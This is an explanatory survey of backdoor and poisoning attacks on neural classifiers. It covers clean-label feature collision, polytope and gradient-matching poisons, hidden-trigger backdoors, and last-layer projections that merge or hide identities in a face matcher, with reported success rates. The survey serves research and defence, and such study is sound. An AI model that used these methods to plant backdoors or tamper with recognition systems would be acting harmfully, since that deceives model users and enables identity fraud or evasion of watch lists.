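# Feature-space attacks that make a neural classifier take one class for another

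## How a classifier represents classes, and how that can be attacked

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. The network uses the pixels to compute a list of intermediate numbers, called features, and then computes the label from the features alone.

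A feature-space attack exploits this bottleneck. The attacker changes the features tied to one label, the target class, until the classifier gives that label to inputs that belong to another, the source class. The classifier might then label stop signs as speed-limit signs while handling almost everything else as before. An attacker can do this by poisoning the training data, editing the weights, or adversarial fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model to plant a behaviour that its users do not want. Common practices create openings for these attacks. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes dataset builders who collect examples from anonymous and unverified web sources, and many developers start from a finished model that somebody else trained.

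### From pixels to scores

*Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) describes the typical design as a deep feature extractor followed by a linear classifier. Each layer of the extractor multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds constants called biases, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. The units that hold the results are called neurons, and their values are called activations. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of units or channels in each layer.

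The activations of the layer just before the output are the features that matter most here. If the layer has 512 activations, it represents an image x as a list h(x) of 512 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional feature space.

The final layer holds one weight vector w and one bias b for each class. It multiplies each feature by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

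score for class c = w_c · h(x) + b_c

The class's output neuron carries this score. The label is the class with the highest score. A further step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers sometimes use feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that strongly activates it.

### Why inputs of one class cluster

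A linear layer can separate two classes only with a flat boundary, so the extractor has to produce features that such a boundary can separate. Training adjusts the extractor and the final layer together to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low probability. Even after every training image is classified correctly, the loss can still fall as the correct class's score rises further above the others, so training keeps pushing the features of all images in a class in much the same direction.

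The usual reference for measurements of how trained classifiers represent classes is *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020). Papyan, Han and Donoho trained 480 models across three network designs and seven image datasets, continuing well after training error had reached zero. The features of each class shrank towards a single point, the class mean. Measured from the overall centre, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of C classes, or about 96 degrees for ten classes. Each class's weight vector became aligned with its class mean. The network's decision rule then reduced to picking the class whose mean was nearest to the input's features.

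Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse, and it remains the standard description; *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) restates it in nearly the same terms. Collapse is a matter of degree, since the clustering starts before training error reaches zero and gradually tightens afterwards (*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, 2024). The 2020 measurements were made on training images, from datasets with classes of equal size. New images may scatter more widely, and the result does not establish where a wholly unfamiliar kind of input will land.

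### A worked example in two dimensions

An example with two features and two classes can show how a label flips. Suppose the stop-sign class has weights (2, −1), the speed-limit class has weights (−1, 2), and both biases are zero. A photograph of a stop sign has features (3, 1), so its stop-sign score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and its speed-limit score is −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1. The classifier labels it "stop sign", with a softmax probability of about 99.8 per cent. The boundary between the classes is the line where the two features are equal.

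| Case | Features | Stop-sign weights | Speed-limit weights | Stop-sign score | Speed-limit score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | 5 | −1 | stop sign |
| Features moved | (1.5, 2) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2.5 | speed limit |
| Weights changed | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 2) | 5 | 8 | speed limit |

In the second row, the point has crossed the boundary. Someone could have moved it by altering the photograph and leaving the network alone, or by altering the extractor so that the same photograph maps to a different point. The final layer does the same arithmetic in either case.

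In the third row, the point is unchanged but the boundary has moved. With the new weights, any input whose second feature is positive gets the speed-limit label. A real speed-limit sign at (1, 3) is still labelled correctly, since its scores went from −1 and 5 to −1 and 8. The two classes have in effect merged, but a test that used only speed-limit signs would not reveal this.

### Attacks on the input, the data and the model

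An attacker's options depend on what the attacker can access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks largely by that access.

An attack on the input leaves the model unchanged. The attacker looks for an adversarial example, which is an input that the model labels wrongly even though it lies within a small distance ε of one the model labels correctly. The attacker must control what the model receives when it is in use, and must either know the model's weights or be able to send it queries and see the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker usually has to compute a new change for each input, but universal patches can fool an unaltered model on many different images. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures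 on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) likens these patches to a "ghost" backdoor. However, what such a patch looks like is determined by the model, and it usually succeeds much less often than a trigger that an attacker has planted.

In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples before someone else trains a model on them. This requires access to only part of the training set and none to the finished model. Some attackers also control the labels, but clean-label poisoning does not require this because every altered example still looks correctly labelled to a person. One clean-label method, feature collision, shifts the features of the altered examples towards those of the input that the attacker wants misclassified. Older poisoning attacks mostly aimed to lower a model's overall accuracy, which its owner will usually notice. A backdoor is a planted behaviour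 that appears only on chosen inputs and leaves ordinary performance nearly unchanged.

The third route is through the model itself. It requires the most access, because the attacker must control the weights at some point before the user receives them. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who hands training over to an outside company. The user fixes the architecture and checks accuracy on held-out images, but within those limits a dishonest trainer can do anything, including setting weights by hand. Gao and colleagues describe a variant called adversarial fine-tuning, which involves no contract between the parties. The attacker downloads a popular model, retrains it on crafted data and puts it back into circulation.

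Adversarial training is a defence in which the defender generates adversarial examples during training and trains the classifier on them with their correct labels. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise the loss on the training images, whereas adversarial training minimises the worst loss that any change of size ε or less to each image could produce. The word "adversarial" describes the examples here, but in "adversarial fine-tuning" it describes the purpose of the person doing the training.

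### Two kinds of trigger

A trigger is whatever in an input sets off the planted behaviour. The familiar kind is a pattern that someone has to add to the input, such as a sticker on a sign or a few bright pixels in a corner.

Gu and colleagues built the first backdoored networks with triggers of this kind in 2017. They added marked images with false labels to the training data of a digit reader, so that a single bright pixel made it read any chosen digit as any other. Across all 90 pairs of digits, the attack failed on at most 0.09 per cent of marked images, while error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. For a detector of US traffic signs, they used a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. The detector classified between 90 and 94 per cent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The attack also worked with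 a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office. In the detector's last convolutional layer, they found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. In the worked example, this roughly corresponds to a third feature that stays at zero on every clean image, so tests on clean images do not reveal it.

The other kind of trigger is membership of a class, so a stop sign can set off the fault with nothing added to the picture. The closest established idea is the semantic backdoor, whose trigger is a natural property of the scene. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives the example of a car in a rare colour. It explains that a pixel pattern requires the attacker to modify the input at the time of use, while a semantic feature can be present in an input that the attacker never touches. Vassilev and colleagues list control over test inputs among the things a backdoor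 attacker needs, which is right for pixel patterns but too strict for natural triggers. Guarding the camera and the scene in front of it does not help when ordinary objects set off the fault. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), input filtering and patch removal also often fail against semantic triggers, because these triggers fit the natural patterns in the data.

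Whether the model is supposed to know the triggering class also matters. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) study the case where it is not. Their attacker adds images from an unrelated distribution to the clean training set, all labelled as the target class, so that the class covers a second kind of thing. They point out that the attacker has a reason to choose images with little or no overlap with the model's real task, because overlap would make the model worse at that task. An attack that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs has this drawback if the model is meant to recognise stop signs. It behaves much like a backdoor on the source class, but it makes the model somewhat worse at its ordinary task.

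### Two metrics, and what an average can hide

For nearly every attack, researchers report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly, and attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that it assigns to the target class. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, adds robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that still get their true label. Attack success rate and robust accuracy can add up to less than 100 per cent, because the model may assign an attacked input to a third class.

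With a pattern trigger, clean accuracy is measured on unmarked images and attack success rate on marked ones. When the trigger is membership of a class that the model should know, the attacked inputs are that class's own test images, so every successful attack also counts as an error in clean accuracy. These errors can reveal the attack, but how easily depends on the number of classes.

If a test set has C classes of equal size, misclassifying every image in one class lowers accuracy by at most 100/C percentage points, which is 10 points with 10 classes, 1 point with 100, and 0.1 point with 1,000. The actual drop is a little smaller because the model was already getting some of those images wrong. One of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained scored 93.65 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Losing a class of average difficulty would reduce its accuracy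 to about 84.3 per cent, a drop most users would question. A network of the same design scored 70.97 per cent on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and losing one class would reduce that to about 70.3 per cent. A network with 1,000 classes and 80 per cent accuracy would fall to 79.92 per cent.

Drops of that size attract no comment. In the traffic-sign experiment of Gu and colleagues, the model backdoored with the bomb trigger averaged 87.1 per cent on clean images, against 90.0 for the baseline model, and they judged the two comparable. Yet its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3 per cent, 12 points below the baseline's 88.3, and the average covered only three classes. They also expected users to catch an earlier poisoning attack, which made a network misclassify a single class with 99 per cent success, because a validation set would expose the poor performance. That seems right with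 ten classes, but with 1,000 it would be true only of a user who checked each class separately. If the classes are unequal in size, overall accuracy falls by the source class's share of the test set, so an attack on a rare class barely changes it, however important that class is to recognise.

This loss is easy to detect with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gives each label to each true class. The source class's row has almost nothing under the correct label. The target class's column holds about twice as many images as it should, so if the two classes are equal in size, roughly half of the "speed limit" labels are wrong. This works only if the test set contains the source class. The test set doesn't contain it for the backdoors that Berta and colleagues study, so both clean accuracy and the confusion matrix can look normal.

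## Poisoned training data that moves the boundary between two classes

A classifier can learn a false boundary from training images that are all correctly labeled. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a method called feature collision. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to take a particular test image of a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The attacker leaves that image unchanged and slightly alters the pixels of an ordinary picture of a speed-limit sign. A person would still label the altered picture, called a poison, "speed limit", but the network's features for it nearly match those of the stop sign. Training on the poison with that label can move the boundary so that the stop sign image also falls on the speed-limit side.

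Shafahi and colleagues use "target" for the attacked image, which this report calls the attacked input, and "base class" for what this report calls the target class. In this report's terms, the poisons in a feature collision are therefore altered pictures of the target class.

### The two terms of the objective

To make a poison, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

‖h(x) − h(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

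Here t is the attacked input, b is an innocent image of the target class, and h is the feature extractor. The first term measures the distance between the features of x and t. The second measures the pixel distance between x and b, and the constant β sets its weight. Both terms can be small at once because a deep network is so nonlinear that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the features, which is also largely why adversarial examples exist.

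A network trained on clean data would assign the poison to the source class, because that is where its features lie. In the training set, however, the poison is labelled as the target class, so retraining adjusts the network until it predicts that label. The attacked input is not in the training set, so misclassifying it adds nothing to the loss. Because its features nearly match the poison's, the retrained network often assigns it to the target class too. Deep k-nearest-neighbour filtering, a defence, relies on the mismatch between a poison's label and the labels of its neighbours in feature space.

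How the target ends up on the wrong side of the boundary depends on which layers the victim retrains. In the earlier two-feature example, a stop sign at (3, 1) got the wrong label either because its features moved or because the final layer's weights changed. Shafahi and colleagues ran two experiments and found one of these mechanisms in each.

### Retraining only the last layer

In transfer learning, a developer takes a trained network, freezes its feature extractor and trains a new final layer for a new task. Each image's features stay fixed during this training, so the new layer can fit the poisoned images only by moving the boundary. The attacker needs to know the extractor but not the rest of the training data. This is plausible because many developers build on the same few public networks.

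Shafahi and colleagues took InceptionV3, a network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and retrained its last layer on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, targeting a different test image each time, and every attack succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6 per cent. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5 per cent by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two more misclassified test images. Koh and Liang's earlier method succeeded 57 per cent of the time on the same task.

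The single poison image rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average. InceptionV3's last layer could still classify every training image correctly, including the poison, because it uses 2,048 features and had to fit only 1,801 images. In two dimensions, the same rotation would have put many other images on the wrong side. Shafahi and colleagues attribute their result to this surplus of weights over images, and warn that attacks on transfer learning will not generally succeed 100 per cent of the time. Adding cats as a third class also added weights, and all 100 attempts still succeeded.

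### Retraining the whole network

The second experiment used a small network and CIFAR-10. The network started from trained weights, but this time every layer could change, and a single poison failed. Before retraining, the poison (a frog picture) and the attacked airplane overlapped in feature space. Retraining moved the poison back among the frogs but left the airplane among the airplanes and the boundary where it was. A poison exploits a flaw in the feature extractor, which retraining the extractor can repair.

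Shafahi and colleagues compare this to adversarial training. The poison is in effect an adversarial example with its correct label, so training on it makes the network more robust. The attack failed for this reason when they made many poisons from the same picture.

The attack worked only when the poisons were made from many different pictures of the target class, each overlaid with a faint copy of the attacked image. With 50 poisons, the network took the attacked bird for a dog in about 60 per cent of trials. The boundary moved by only fractions of a degree, but the feature extractor changed so that the bird's features lay among those of the dogs. The attack worked better on images at the edge of their class, succeeding on 70 per cent of the 50 airplanes that the network was least sure of, compared with 53 per cent of airplanes chosen at random.

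The faint overlay makes the term "clean-label" somewhat less apt. Shafahi and colleagues concede that their frog poisons did not always look clean, although the dog poisons looked better.

### Surrounding the attacked input

In both experiments, the attacker knew the victim's network. Feature collision does much worse without that knowledge. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) explained why in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. Two networks trained on the same pictures develop different features, so two images that coincide in one feature space may lie well apart in another. An attacker can try to make the poison collide with the attacked input in several substitute networks at once, but each network adds hundreds or thousands of feature values to match, and the poison starts to look like the attacked input. In one of their examples, most of a fish became visible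 in a picture of a hook.

Closeness is also not quite what the attacker needs. Zhu and colleagues drew a two-dimensional case in which the two poisons are the nearest points to the attacked input and a linear classifier still labels that input correctly. They replaced the collision with a looser condition, that the attacked input should lie inside the region spanned by several poisons, called their convex polytope. In symbols,

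h(t) = c₁h(p₁) + … + c_k h(p_k), with every c_j ≥ 0 and the c_j adding up to 1.

If this holds, any linear final layer that gives all the poisons the target class must also give it to the attacked input. The margin at a point is the target class's score minus the score of some other class. Because the scores are linear in the features, the margin at h(t) is the weighted average of the margins at the poisons, which are all positive, so it is positive too. Suppose two poisons with speed-limit labels have features (2, 0) and (4, 2). The stop sign's features, (3, 1), lie midway between them and match neither. If retraining produces margins of 1 and 3 at the poisons, the margin at the stop sign is 2, so the classifier labels it a speed-limit sign.

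The converse also holds. If the attacked input lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels every poison as the attacker wants and still classifies the attacked input correctly. The guarantee covers every possible final layer, but only for the extractor in which the condition holds. With an unknown extractor, the attacker cannot be sure that the input will stay inside the polytope, though this is more likely than an exact match with a poison's features.

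To test this, Zhu and colleagues retrained the last layer of eight kinds of network on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisoned ship images. They targeted 50 frog images one at a time, trying to get each classified as a ship. Two of the eight network designs were not used to make the poisons. Feature collision never succeeded on more than half the frogs, whereas the polytope method succeeded on about half or more on most networks. The polytope method still transferred when the victim network shared no training images with the substitute networks used to make the poisons.

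When the victim retrained the whole network, poisons that surrounded the frog only in the last layer's features almost never succeeded. The guarantee assumes that the features stay fixed, and retraining the whole network changes them. A version that surrounded the frog in the features of several layers succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on network designs that the attacker had used as substitutes, but it was still very hard to transfer to GoogLeNet, whose structure was less similar.

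### Crossing the boundary without a collision

Collision and polytope attacks work indirectly, by arranging the features in a way that ought to lead to the wrong label. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) optimizes directly for the wrong label, which involves two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training on a given set of images. The outer problem is to find small changes to some of those images that make the trained network give the attacked input the wrong label. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so MetaPoison simulates a few steps of training and estimates how a change to each poisoned image would affect the result. It averages over many partly trained networks because the attacker cannot know the random starting point of the victim's training.

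Huang and colleagues first repeated the whole-network experiment of 2018, in which the victim starts from trained weights. Their attack reached 100 per cent success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 training images and needed no overlay. Their feature plots showed that, before retraining, the poisons neither coincided with the attacked input nor lay within its class. After retraining, the attacked input had crossed to the poisons' side. Retraining had changed the extractor so that it pushed this one input towards the target class, as in the multi-poison frog experiment, but without any initial overlap between the poisons and the input.

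MetaPoison's larger advance was against networks trained from random weights. Feature collision needs a feature extractor that already exists and will survive training, and these networks have none. It never succeeded in Huang and colleagues' tests, however many poisons they used. With 1 per cent of the training images poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded between 40 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Most of that success disappeared when the poisoned share fell to 0.1 per cent.

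They also tried Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on uploaded images. With 0.5 per cent of the images poisoned, more than 15 per cent of attempts succeeded. This is far below the laboratory figures, but the service keeps its design hidden, so they knew nothing about the network or how it was trained.

The poisons need not come from the target class. Huang and colleagues altered only images of the source class, birds in one test and airplanes in another, to make the classifier mislabel one chosen bird or airplane. This succeeded in 100 per cent of cases for birds and 95 per cent for airplanes. The attack poisoned 10 per cent of the training set, and the wrong labels were spread over several classes, so the attacker could not control which one the image received.

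### From one chosen image to any marked image

Each of these attacks changes the label of one particular image, whereas a backdoor usually affects many. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) extended feature collision to a whole class of inputs, using a small coloured patch as the trigger. Each poison looks like an ordinary picture of the target class, but its features lie close to those of a source-class picture with the patch on it. The attack matches the poisons to many such pictures, with the patch in random places, so together they cover the region of feature space where patched source images fall. After training, the classifier assigns unseen source-class images to the target class when they carry the patch, although the patch never appeared in a training image.

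For the main tests, Saha and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image network, and trained a new last layer to tell two ImageNet classes apart. They averaged the results over ten random pairs of classes, with 800 clean training images per class. The attack success rates below are 100 per cent minus the accuracy they report on patched source images, because with two classes every misclassified source image is assigned to the target class. The last column shows results for the 2017 method of Gu and colleagues.

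| Poisons | Share of the target class's training images | Clean accuracy | Success, hidden trigger | Success, visible trigger and false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 98.8% | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 11% | 98.2% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 200 | 20% | 97.6% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 | 33% | 96.1% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

Using correct labels and hiding the patch weakened the attack surprisingly little here. But the attack used many poisons for the size of the task, and each doubling of their number brought a smaller gain than the one before. Adding 400 poisons also lowered accuracy on clean data by about three percentage points from the clean classifier's 99.3 per cent.

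The attack was harder on larger tasks. In a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier with only the last layer retrained, it succeeded 36 per cent of the time with 400 poisoned images and 63 per cent with 1,000, which is nearly as many images as ImageNet holds for a typical class. An attack that tried to redirect images from every class, instead of one source class, succeeded on 31 per cent of patched images in a 20-class task, where chance would give 5 per cent.

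Because the method relies on a collision, it should weaken once the features can change. To test this, Saha and colleagues made poisons that collided in the features of an earlier layer, then trained either the final layer alone or all three of the network's last layers from scratch. The attack's success rate fell from about 50 per cent with one layer trained to about 35 per cent with three. The drop is consistent with the frog experiment, but its size is uncertain because results varied widely between pairs of classes (a standard deviation of 16 to 18 points). The convolutional layers, which extract most of the features, stayed frozen in both cases, so the test does not show what full retraining would do.

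### What recent tests find

These early papers each used their own networks, classes and numbers of poisoned examples. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the attacks' success depended heavily on such choices and might not carry over to realistic settings. They built a common benchmark, which two recent studies use.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, reran three of the attacks on CIFAR-10 before testing their own defence. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images and made 20 attempts in each setting. Feature collision, with only the last layer retrained, succeeded in 15 to 35 per cent of attempts, depending on how much the pixels could change. This is far below the 100 per cent reported in 2018 and supports the warning given with that figure. Bullseye polytope, a later version of the surrounding idea that places the attacked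 input near the centre of the poisons, succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of attempts. Gradient matching chooses poisons whose effect on the weights resembles the effect of training on the attacked input with the wrong label. It succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of attempts against networks trained from scratch.

Success rates vary widely around averages like these. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching on 100 airplane pictures, with each of the other nine classes as the target class, and repeated each combination of picture and target class eight times. The attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average, but it succeeded every time for 59 per cent of the combinations and less than 40 per cent of the time for 17 per cent of them.

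Much of the difference came from how consistently clean networks classified the image during training. The attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the 50 airplanes that clean networks got right most consistently, and 94 per cent of the time on the 50 they got right least consistently. The second figure probably overstates the attack's effect, because the clean model already gave the attacker's chosen label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations across all ten classes. The transfer-learning test avoids this problem, because Xu and colleagues kept only images that every clean network had classified correctly by the end of training. In that test, feature collision succeeded on 1.2 per cent of the hard-to-attack images and 28 per cent of the easy ones, while bullseye polytope succeeded on 50 and 95 per cent.

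Success also depended on the network. With VGG-13 instead of ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded on only 9 to 22 per cent of the hard images, and bullseye polytope succeeded on none.

Neither study used a training set close to the size of a modern one. The largest was Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes, and the two studies' results on it conflict. Han and colleagues got a 30 per cent success rate from bullseye polytope with 250 poisons. Xu and colleagues used the same attack and the same type of network with only 50 poisons, and their group averages ranged from 34 to 75 per cent. The difference may be because Xu and colleagues attacked images of a single class and tried only two target classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues' complaint about test conditions still seems to apply.

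Xu and colleagues also assume a strong attacker, who knows the clean training set, the network design and the training method, and replaces clean images rather than just adding new ones. They note that attacks through substitute networks do much worse. The number of poisons needed is another obstacle. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that an outsider could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a web-scale image collection. That is about 40,000 images, but only a hundredth of the share used in these CIFAR-10 tests. When Xu and colleagues cut the share from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent for pictures of dogs, the success rate fell from 96 to 26 per cent on the hard images and from 99 to 66 per cent on the easy ones. Theory and experiments on language models address the separate question of whether the share or the absolute number of poisons decides the outcome on a much larger set.

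Clean-label backdoors have advanced beyond the hidden trigger. Han and colleagues tested four newer ones against ResNet-18 trained from scratch, poisoning a tenth of the target class, or 1 per cent of the whole training set. Without a defence, the network assigned between 90 and 94 per cent of triggered images from the other nine classes to the target class. Not all clean-label backdoors therefore share the weakness that Saha and colleagues found in their method when they retrained more layers. Human checking may offer little protection. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of poisons that altered an image's features but left its label unchanged.

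Most of this research still uses small image tasks. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), for example, compares its attack with earlier ones on datasets such as CIFAR-10-S and ImageNet-10-S, and sets the poison rate at 20 per cent for all the earlier attacks.

### Sound, text and other data

Feature collision also works on audio. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) gives the same two-part objective for recordings, with one term for the features and one for how similar the poison sounds to the original. In *DRL-CLBA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a collision to plant a backdoor in speech classifiers, hiding the trigger in the sound and poisoning 0.8 per cent of the training data. Across four network designs, the attack's success rate was 85 to 93 per cent against classifiers of spoken commands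 and speakers, and 72 to 86 per cent against classifiers of emotion. They suggest that emotional speech is harder to attack because its features are more scattered. When the victim's network differed from the one used to make the poisons, the success rate on a set of spoken commands was 77 to 84 per cent. This drop is much smaller than the one for image collisions in 2019, though the speech tasks had at most 50 classes.

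Tabular data are also vulnerable. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) studies vehicles that jointly train a detector of malicious data. The attacker changes selected features of benign examples to values typical of malicious ones and keeps the "benign" label. As the number of attacked vehicles grew, malicious examples with the same changed features passed as benign more often, while accuracy on clean data hardly changed.

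Text is harder to poison than images because it has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the main difficulty is inserting a trigger that fits the original sentence and preserves its meaning. Many attacks on text therefore swap words for synonyms, as *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports. That review also proposes treating "clean-label" as a matter of degree, measured by whether a person would still assign the same label. *CBV* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor for models that take images and answer in text, which makes the model write "dog" where the picture shows people. The paper notes that earlier clean-label work had mainly dealt with image and video classifiers.

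## Tampering with the weights of a trained model

Poisoning depends on someone else's training run to create the false boundary. An attacker with access to the trained model can move the boundary directly by changing the weights, as in the traffic-sign example. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives, for simple networks, exact formulas for the smallest weight change that flips the label of a single input. Changing the labels of a whole class without affecting the others is harder, and the clearest demonstration is in face recognition.

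### How a face matcher compares two photographs

An ordinary classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes. Most face recognition systems cannot work that way, because they must handle people who were not in the training data, such as a new employee or a traveller at a border. Instead, they decide whether two photographs show the same person. The usual design, a Siamese network, runs both photographs through the same feature extractor and measures the distance between the two resulting points. If the distance is below a fixed threshold, the system reports a match.

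The distance usually depends only on direction. Draw a line from the origin of feature space to each point, and the system in effect measures the angle θ between the lines:

cos θ = h(x₁) · h(x₂) / (‖h(x₁)‖ ‖h(x₂)‖)

In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) attacked FaceNet, a widely used face recognition system that reduces a photograph of 76,800 numbers to 512 features. Training gathers the feature vectors of each person's photographs into a narrow cone and spreads different people's cones apart. A 512-dimensional space has room for a huge number of cones nearly at right angles to each other. This clustering resembles what Papyan and colleagues measured in ordinary classifiers, except that here it has to extend to people the network has never seen.

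A face matcher's last weight matrix produces the features, with no layer of class scores after it. Anyone who edits that matrix therefore changes the space in which the system compares faces.

### Merged classes and shattered classes

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir define two backdoors whose only trigger is a person's identity. The merged-classes backdoor makes the model report a match between any photograph of one chosen person and any photograph of another. The shattered-class backdoor makes it report a mismatch between any two different photographs of the same chosen person. Neither should change the model's decisions about anyone else.

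Merging is the face-matching counterpart of making a classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs, except that each person passes for the other. It could let someone travel on another person's passport. Shattering could hide a person from a watch list, or prevent street cameras from linking two sightings of the same unidentified person.

A border officer can defeat a backdoor that depends on a hat or a pair of glasses by asking the traveller to take them off. This doesn't work if the backdoor depends on the traveller's identity. A defence that searches for the worn object that sets off a backdoor, like the one in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), also fails because there is no such object to find.

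Zehavi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the trained model and some photographs of the chosen people, but no access to the training data, photographs of other people, the matching threshold or the database of faces that the system will eventually search. The attacker edits only the last layer and does no further training. They imagine someone downloading a public model, editing it and republishing it as a fine-tuned version, which is believable because only the last layer has changed.

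### Why a linear change is enough

The edit is a projection that removes every point's component along one chosen direction in feature space. For example, projecting a globe along its axis flattens it onto the plane of the equator, so points that differed only in height land on the same spot.

The projection merges two people's clusters by removing the direction that joins their centres. For example, with three features, photographs of three people might cluster around (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that every pair of clusters is 90 degrees apart. The first two clusters differ along the direction (1, −1, 0). Removing that direction moves both centres to (½, ½, 0), which reduces the angle between them from 90 degrees to zero. The third cluster's centre has no component along the removed direction, so it stays where it was, at a right angle to the merged pair.

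To shatter one person, the projection removes that person's direction. Suppose two photographs of the first person have features (1, 0.1, −0.1) and (1, −0.1, 0.1), which are about 16 degrees apart. Removing the first feature leaves (0, 0.1, −0.1) and (0, −0.1, 0.1), which point in opposite directions. The photographs matched because of the large component they shared, and now only their small differences remain. With 512 features, the remaining vectors mostly end up nearly at right angles rather than opposite each other, but that angle is still well past the threshold.

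Removing one direction barely changes the angles between other people's feature vectors. In d dimensions, a vector's component along a randomly chosen direction accounts on average for 1/d of its squared length, which is about 0.2 per cent with 512 features. The effect would be larger for someone whose features lie close to the removed direction.

A projection is multiplication by a matrix, so it can be combined with the last layer's weight matrix into a single matrix. The edited model has the same layers and the same number of weights as before, and only the values in the last layer change. Zehavi and colleagues illustrated the geometry with a digit classifier that had only three features. A projection merged the clusters of two digits and kept the other eight apart.

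Merging produces a cone wider than the two original ones, so some pairs inside it can exceed the threshold. In the example, both people's vectors shrink from length 1 to about 0.71, while the differences between photographs of the same person stay about the same size. Two photographs at (1, 0, 0.1) and (1, 0, −0.1) therefore go from 11 to 16 degrees apart. Zehavi and colleagues partly corrected this by also stretching the space along the merged direction, which narrows the cone but distorts everyone else's features a little more.

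### What the face experiments found

Zehavi and colleagues measured ordinary performance on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test with 3,000 matched and 3,000 mismatched pairs of photographs. They took the attacked people from a separate collection, computed each edit from 90% of a person's pictures and measured its success on the remaining 10%. Each figure is an average over 100 attacks.

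After the attack merged the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, the system classified photographs of the two as the same person 98.47 per cent of the time. For three other pairs, also chosen because they look very different, the rate was between 98.14 and 98.46 per cent. Randomly chosen pairs had a rate of 94.82 per cent, so a difference in appearance did not make the attack less effective. One possible reason for the higher rates is that the network was trained on many photographs of famous people and clusters them tightly, which would make the merged cone narrower, but the experiment did not test this.

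Shattering worked about as well. They hid ten celebrities one at a time, and the system failed to match two photographs of the hidden person in 97.02 to 98.31 per cent of cases. They had picked the celebrities with the most photographs in the collection, expecting these people to be the hardest to hide.

The results on randomly chosen people show where merging is weaker. The "look-alike" test replaces the mismatched pairs in LFW with pairs of people who resemble each other.

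| FaceNet weights trained on | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after shattering | Failed matches, shattered person | Accuracy after merging | False matches, merged pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | Look-alike | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
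| CASIA-WebFace | Look-alike | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

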